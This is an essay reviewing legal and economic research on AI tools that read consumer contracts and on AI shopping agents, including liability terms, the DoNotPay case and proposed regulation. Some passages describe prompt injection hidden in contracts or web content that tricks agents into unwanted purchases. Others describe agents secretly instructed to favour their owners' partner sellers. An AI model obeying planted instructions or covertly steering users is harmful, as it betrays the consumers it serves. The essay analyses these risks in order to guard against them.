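The economist Lionel Page (2026) argues in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* that AI can help people search and understand what they are buying, as well as defend themselves afterwards. He begins with a man who subscribed to the *New York Times* online and then found that he had to phone to cancel. The man never phoned, and the payments stopped only after someone stole his credit card and he had to cancel the card.

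Page attributes such practices to how hard customers find it to compare firms and leave them. Bad firms survive because too few customers leave, and firms can write their contracts in ways that make comparison harder. If AI makes comparing and switching easy, bad firms should lose customers. Unlike help with a complaint, this could improve the contract for everyone, because the pressure on firms comes from buyers who leave or never sign.

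One result Page cites also shows how hard this may be. The economist Peter Diamond found that even small search costs can let firms charge monopoly prices under some conditions. Suppose every shop charges $10 and visiting another costs the buyer $1. A shop can raise its price to $10.90 without losing anyone, because buyers would save only 90 cents by going elsewhere. The others can follow, and the increases can continue until all the shops charge the monopoly price. Cutting the cost of a visit to ten cents makes each increase smaller, but prices can still reach the monopoly level. Prices fall if enough buyers compare every offer at practically no cost.

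AI could create such buyers, who would affect prices much as the informed minority affects terms. But they would have to compare terms as well as prices. If their tools ranked insurance by premium alone, an insurer could win customers by cutting the premium and narrowing the cover.

Birch (2026), in *There's No Such Thing As "Small Print" Anymore*, goes further than Page and declares business models that rely on obfuscation and inertia dead. His example is car insurance, where bots can read and compare every policy. But his conclusion depends on large numbers of customers using bots and acting on what they find, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

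### Does the law hold the tools back?

Rory Van Loo, a law professor, offered a different explanation in 2026 for why consumers are not stronger. He argued that they lack adequate digital help from third parties, and that the law is partly responsible. In the 1930s, Congress passed laws that supported unions for workers and brokers for investors, but its consumer legislation dealt only with sellers and buyers, not with third parties who might help buyers.

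Sellers have since used law and technology to keep such helpers out. They sue for breach of contract, trademark infringement, trespass or unauthorised computer access. Many terms of service forbid bots, which obstructs tools that could protect people from those same terms. Sellers can also cut off access to their data. PriceZombie, a start-up that showed shoppers how Amazon's prices had changed over time, reportedly lost 90 percent of its revenue within days after Amazon did this, and closed soon afterwards. More recently, Amazon has blocked AI shopping tools from outside companies.

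These barriers affect some functions of a smart reader more than others. A consumer can paste a contract into a chatbot without asking permission, so simplification and explanation need little cooperation from the seller. Sellers can obstruct benchmarking most easily, because it needs an up-to-date collection of rival firms' contracts.

Van Loo proposes giving consumers' helpers a right of access to firms' data and, in some cases, a legal duty of loyalty to the consumer. He cites credit cards as proof that law can create effective help. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 requires American card companies to investigate disputed charges, and they may withhold the money from the merchant in the meantime. Card companies handled about 109 million disputed payments in North America in 2024, most of them from consumers. A cardholder does not need an intimidating letter to be taken seriously, so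 this help avoids the signalling problem Hoffman describes, though it still settles disputes one at a time.

Evidence from Israel bears more directly on whether help before a purchase can benefit everyone. A law there made retail stores publish their prices in machine-readable form, and a study found that prices fell by 4 to 5 percent within two years. Shoppers who never compared prices could benefit too. Van Loo acknowledges that the result comes from a single market and that comparison tools may not have caused the fall. Prices are much easier to compare than contracts, so a similar law for contract terms might achieve less.

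## Can the tools be turned against consumers, and what does Becher say now?

Van Loo would impose a duty of loyalty on some of the digital tools that help consumers. Without one, a tool that reads contracts could work against its user. The firm that writes a contract could word it to mislead the model, a friendly summary could lead consumers to trust the terms more than they should, or the tool's owner could build it to favour the owner's interests. The evidence for these dangers is uneven, and very little of it comes from consumer contracts.

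### Contracts written to mislead a model

Arbel and Becher warned in 2022 that firms could write adversarial attacks into their contracts. There appears to be no documented case of this in a consumer contract. The concern is more established for AI agents that browse and buy. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, cautions that malicious instructions in web content could trick an agent into purchases its user never wanted, according to a summary of his article in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

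Hiding an instruction in a contract is risky because the firm shows the text to every customer and may have to produce it in court, where the instruction would be evidence of deception. But a firm might not need to hide anything. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues found that about 10 percent of AI summaries leaned towards the early part of the source text. They tested reviews and news interviews, mostly with small or older models. If the same holds for contracts, a firm could open with a reassuring promise, qualify it much later, and get a rosy summary from ordinary prose. It would be hard to prove that the firm arranged the text to influence AI summaries.

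### Trust that the terms have not earned

Plain language can help a company even when its terms are bad. Tari Dagogo-Jack and Tim Samples, of the University of Georgia, ran five studies in which people saw terms of use with or without plain-language captions. According to Terry College of Business' *Do you trust me now?*, people were more trusting of companies that supplied captions, and more willing to give them personal information.

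Part of the captions' appeal was symbolic, because a company that explains its contract seems to be on the customer's side. Reading them could have the opposite effect, since someone who learns that a company may use her data however it wants, and that she has no legal recourse, has good reason to keep her data to herself. The people most at risk are therefore those who notice the captions but don't read them. Dagogo-Jack and Samples warn of "privacy washing", in which marketers use friendly summaries to make a company seem trustworthy.

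The companies supplied the captions in these studies, so the results may not carry over to a tool that the consumer chooses. A summary from an independent tool does not make the company look open. The distinction is less clear when an AI developer explains its own contract, as Anthropic does by using its model to simplify its user terms.

AI summaries can also change what people decide to buy, although the evidence concerns product reviews rather than contracts. Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading the summaries and 52 percent after reading the original reviews. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage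 points, a relative increase of about 62 percent.

An ordinary summary would probably have a much smaller effect, because the researchers picked examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports that summaries turned only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of product reviews from negative to positive, depending on the model. GPT-3.5's summaries were more favourable than the review in 7.9 percent of cases and less favourable in 8.1 percent, so they did not consistently push people towards buying. The experiment is better evidence of what a tool's owner could achieve by deliberately slanting summaries than of what ordinary summaries do.

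### Tools that favour their owner

According to The Regulatory Review, a developer can give a shopping agent hidden instructions to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Companies already advertise AI's power to sell. Bartholomew and Becher (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, cite Salesforce's promise that its agents can "effortlessly upsell" and Mastercard's report that its shopping assistant turns browsers into buyers at a rate 15 to 20 percent higher than traditional search. These are sales claims, and neither shows that customers ended up worse off. Mastercard's higher rate might partly reflect shoppers finding what they wanted more easily.

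Frank Pasquale and Vanna Carter, of Cornell Law School, apply the worry to contracts in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (2025). They imagine data-hungry firms jointly offering free agents that explain privacy terms and play down the risks. App stores could promote these agents and rank stricter ones lower. They cite search engines as a precedent, because the line between paid and unpaid results was clear at first and faded over time.

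This scenario is hypothetical, and they do not claim that any firm has done it. If one did, its users would have trouble noticing, because they use the tool to avoid reading the contract themselves.

### Who pays for a wrong explanation?

Usually the consumer does. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026), Newman and Sawicki examined the terms of 86 AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude.

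| Term | Share of tools | What it means for a misled user |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% | The provider does not promise a correct answer |
| Excludes some kinds of damages | 96.5% | The user may be unable to claim for losses that followed from the answer |
| Purports to bar negligence claims | 84.9% | The user may have no claim even if the provider was careless |
| Fixes or caps damages | 83.7% | The user can recover only a limited sum |
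| Requires arbitration | 54.7% | Most disputes stay out of court |

A renter who pays $20 a month for a chatbot could lose a $1,500 deposit because it misread a deadline. The liability cap for Adobe's image generator, Firefly, is typical at $100 or the last three months' fees, whichever is greater. Under a cap like that, the renter could recover at most $100, because three months' fees come to $60, and she would first have to overcome the other exclusions.

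American courts generally enforce warranty exclusions and, increasingly, waivers of negligence claims. The law is less settled on whether a provider can exclude whole categories of damages in a consumer contract. Some findings favour users. Arbitration clauses are less common in the tools' terms than in other online contracts, 66 percent of which had them in an earlier survey. Of the 47 tools that require arbitration, 31 still allow claims in small claims court.

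These terms are standard-form contracts, so the no-reading problem applies to the tool as well. Newman and Sawicki doubt that better consent notices would help. They want lawmakers to void the most one-sided terms and penalise firms that use many of them, because even an unenforceable clause can discourage people from making a claim. Arbel and Becher had worried that a tool could have the same effect by accurately repeating an invalid term.

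Regulators can take action when customers can't. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check its legal features. It also challenged a claim that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website using only an email address.

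DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC's order, issued in February 2025 according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order over bogus 'robot lawyer' AI claims* (2025), requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming without evidence that its service can substitute for a professional.

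The case was about advertising, so it doesn't establish that a provider must compensate someone for a wrong answer. A company that makes few promises and uses broad disclaimers could avoid both the FTC's objection and most private claims. That strategy makes sense for the provider, but it leaves the user to bear the loss.

Consumers face greater risk when software also accepts the contract for them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law for American states, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. Pasquale and Carter point out that such rules may bind a consumer to a contract that her electronic agent accepted by mistake. She might try to recover her loss from the developer, but the law on developers' liability is unsettled.

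### Becher's hopes for AI in law

Becher remains optimistic about what AI could do for the legal system. In *LexOptima* (2025), he and Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, propose a model in which communities supply data and algorithms, and AI uses them to generate law that fits the context and provide personalised legal services. They expect wider access to justice and less bias. They also name obstacles, including privacy, opaque algorithms and resistance from those who benefit from the current system.

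Becher and Alarie's book *Superjustice*, which Oxford University Press announced for 2026, has similar aims. According to the description in TaxProf Blog's *Becher & Alarie*, justice would become a service open to everyone, and law would adapt to individual circumstances. In another article, summarised in The Regulatory Review, they argue that AI agents could flag legal risks before harm occurs, as a smart reader would for a single contract.

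### Shopping agents

Becher is warier when a retailer controls the AI. He wrote *The End of Shopping* with Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo. Its abstract, in Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*, describes AI shopping agents that can open accounts, cancel subscriptions and complete purchases without human oversight. Bartholomew and Becher presented the argument to general readers in July 2026 in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*.

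The July essay still lists reading contracts among the benefits of agents. An agent can parse "impenetrable terms of service", track prices and digest thousands of reviews, while avoiding some of the biases that mislead human shoppers. In their earlier essay, Bartholomew and Becher wrote that agents can also help people spot unfavourable fine print.

Their economic worry is about who controls the agents. Once an agent decides which products a shopper sees, which sellers come first and when to buy, it becomes part of the market's infrastructure. Dominant retail platforms that own the leading agents may favour their own products and partners. Shoppers may be less suspicious of a biased ranking than of a salesperson, because the ranking can look like neutral optimisation. The same conflict of interest could affect advice about contracts, since a marketplace has little reason to build an agent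 that recommends a rival because of the rival's better returns policy.

They also think people lose something when they stop shopping for themselves. An agent that learns from past purchases may hold a person to old tastes. Automatic buying removes the pleasure of looking forward to a purchase, and a gift that software chose may mean less. People also express their values through what they buy or boycott. Bartholomew and Becher cite a study in which people booking travel learned their choices were predictable and then chose options that did not match their stated preferences.

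Their most speculative claim is that comparing products builds habits of judgment that people carry into civic life. The July essay offers no evidence for it.

Few of these losses apply to fine print. Hardly anyone reads contracts for pleasure or to express an identity, so consumers could hand over this part of shopping while losing little personally. The concern about who owns the agent still applies.

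In 2022, Arbel and Becher described a tool that explains a contract to a person who then decides. A shopping agent may also make the decision, so a buyer could take on obligations she understands no better than before. The main adversary then was the firm that wrote the contract, but now it may also be the company that supplies the agent. The earlier work focused on tools that make mistakes or can be tricked, while Bartholomew and Becher are more concerned that shopping agents may "succeed all too well".

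Becher still thinks that software can usefully read contracts and that the law must keep protecting the people who use it. His later essays don't retract the 2022 argument and deal with a different technology, so any claim that he has changed his mind would be an inference. His work with Alarie suggests a different inference, that his optimism depends on who controls the AI. Communities play a large part in *LexOptima*, while retail platforms dominate the essays on shopping.

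### Would anyone read the labels?

Bartholomew and Becher want regulators to act before the platforms' design choices become hard to change. Their main proposal is an "algorithmic nutrition label", which would show what sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations. Independent auditors would verify the labels, and the public could inspect them.

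Becher's proposal for a new disclosure is surprising, because he has spent years studying contracts that consumers don't read. Bartholomew and Becher also argue that existing disclosure laws are designed for a human buyer who may no longer be there. Pasquale and Carter raise a similar doubt about a European Law Institute proposal to make digital assistants disclose conflicts of interest, since consumers may not read or understand those disclosures either.

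One reply is that shoppers would not have to read the labels themselves. An auditor could give an agent 1,000 test purchases in which an affiliated seller and an independent one offer identical goods on identical terms. A neutral agent choosing at random would pick the affiliated seller about 500 times, and rarely fewer than 470 or more than 530. If an agent labelled as free of favouritism picked the affiliated seller 700 times, a regulator would have strong evidence of a false claim, much like the untested claims in the DoNotPay case.

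An auditor who doesn't depend on the platforms for income is a better safeguard than other software that reads the labels and warns shoppers when an agent favours its owner's products. Shoppers would have to trust that second tool, whose owner may have interests of its own.

Even an accurate label only reveals favouritism, which won't decrease unless users are willing to leave or the law forbids it. Bartholomew and Becher's second proposal, data portability, would make leaving easier by letting people take their preferences, histories and agent profiles to a competing service. They also want every agent to have an "off button" for purchasing decisions with personal, cultural or political significance, such as gifts and boycotts. The abstract of *The End of Shopping* also proposes age limits.

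Finally, they recommend sunset clauses, so that the rules expire unless lawmakers renew them. This would clear away rules that the technology has made obsolete, but it fits poorly with their warning that entrenched industries tend to block regulation. A platform that lost the first vote would get another chance to defeat the rules at renewal, perhaps with more money and more users.

### Agents as a substitute for law

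Pasquale and Carter see consumer agents as a "second-best" response. They would prefer strong public regulation of data collection, but think it very unlikely at the federal level in the United States. Their essay responds to a proposal by Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu that courts stop treating most online boilerplate as binding. If courts agreed, firms would have to ask for consent in short, clear terms. Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read even those, so they suggest that an agent interview its user about privacy and then automatically reject terms the user doesn't want.

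Even a perfectly loyal agent would leave a problem that individuals can't solve. If a bank pays each of a million customers $5 for tracking data that is worth $60 per customer once combined, each customer may be happy with the $5, but the bank gets $60 million of data for $5 million. Pasquale and Carter suggest, as a starting point, that firms pay at least 66 percent of the data's value, which here would be $39.60 per customer. They expect firms to hire experts to argue that the data is worth less.

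They would also consider licensing consumer agents, imposing duties of loyalty on them, or having the government build its own. They fear that, without such steps, the companies that erode privacy could come to control the tools meant to protect it, which would leave data-protection policy in private hands.

In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, Busch asks more directly whether AI reading should change what the law requires. Busch considers two ways lawmakers could respond to agents that can process far more information than people can. They could relax disclosure duties, on the theory that a consumer with an agent needs less protection. Or they could require more detailed, machine-readable disclosures and let the agent pick out what matters to its user.

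Busch discusses relaxing disclosure duties as a policy option but gives no example of a court or legislature that has done so. He prefers more disclosure, because relaxing the duties would shift risk to consumers and make their protection depend on the quality of their agents. His concern is close to Arbel and Becher's warning about premature complacency, although neither Busch's post nor Pasquale and Carter's essay mentions smart readers.

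His examples from EU law suggest the opposite. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish key information in a machine-readable format, and digital product passports will become mandatory for various goods between 2026 and 2030. In the United States, according to The Regulatory Review, Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would require agents to keep records and to act only within an authorisation that the user can revoke.

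Machine-readable contracts could also make benchmarking easier. But a disclosure long enough to be useful to an agent would overwhelm someone who shops without an agent. Busch's preferred approach could leave those shoppers worse informed than they are now, unless firms also had to keep a short version for people.
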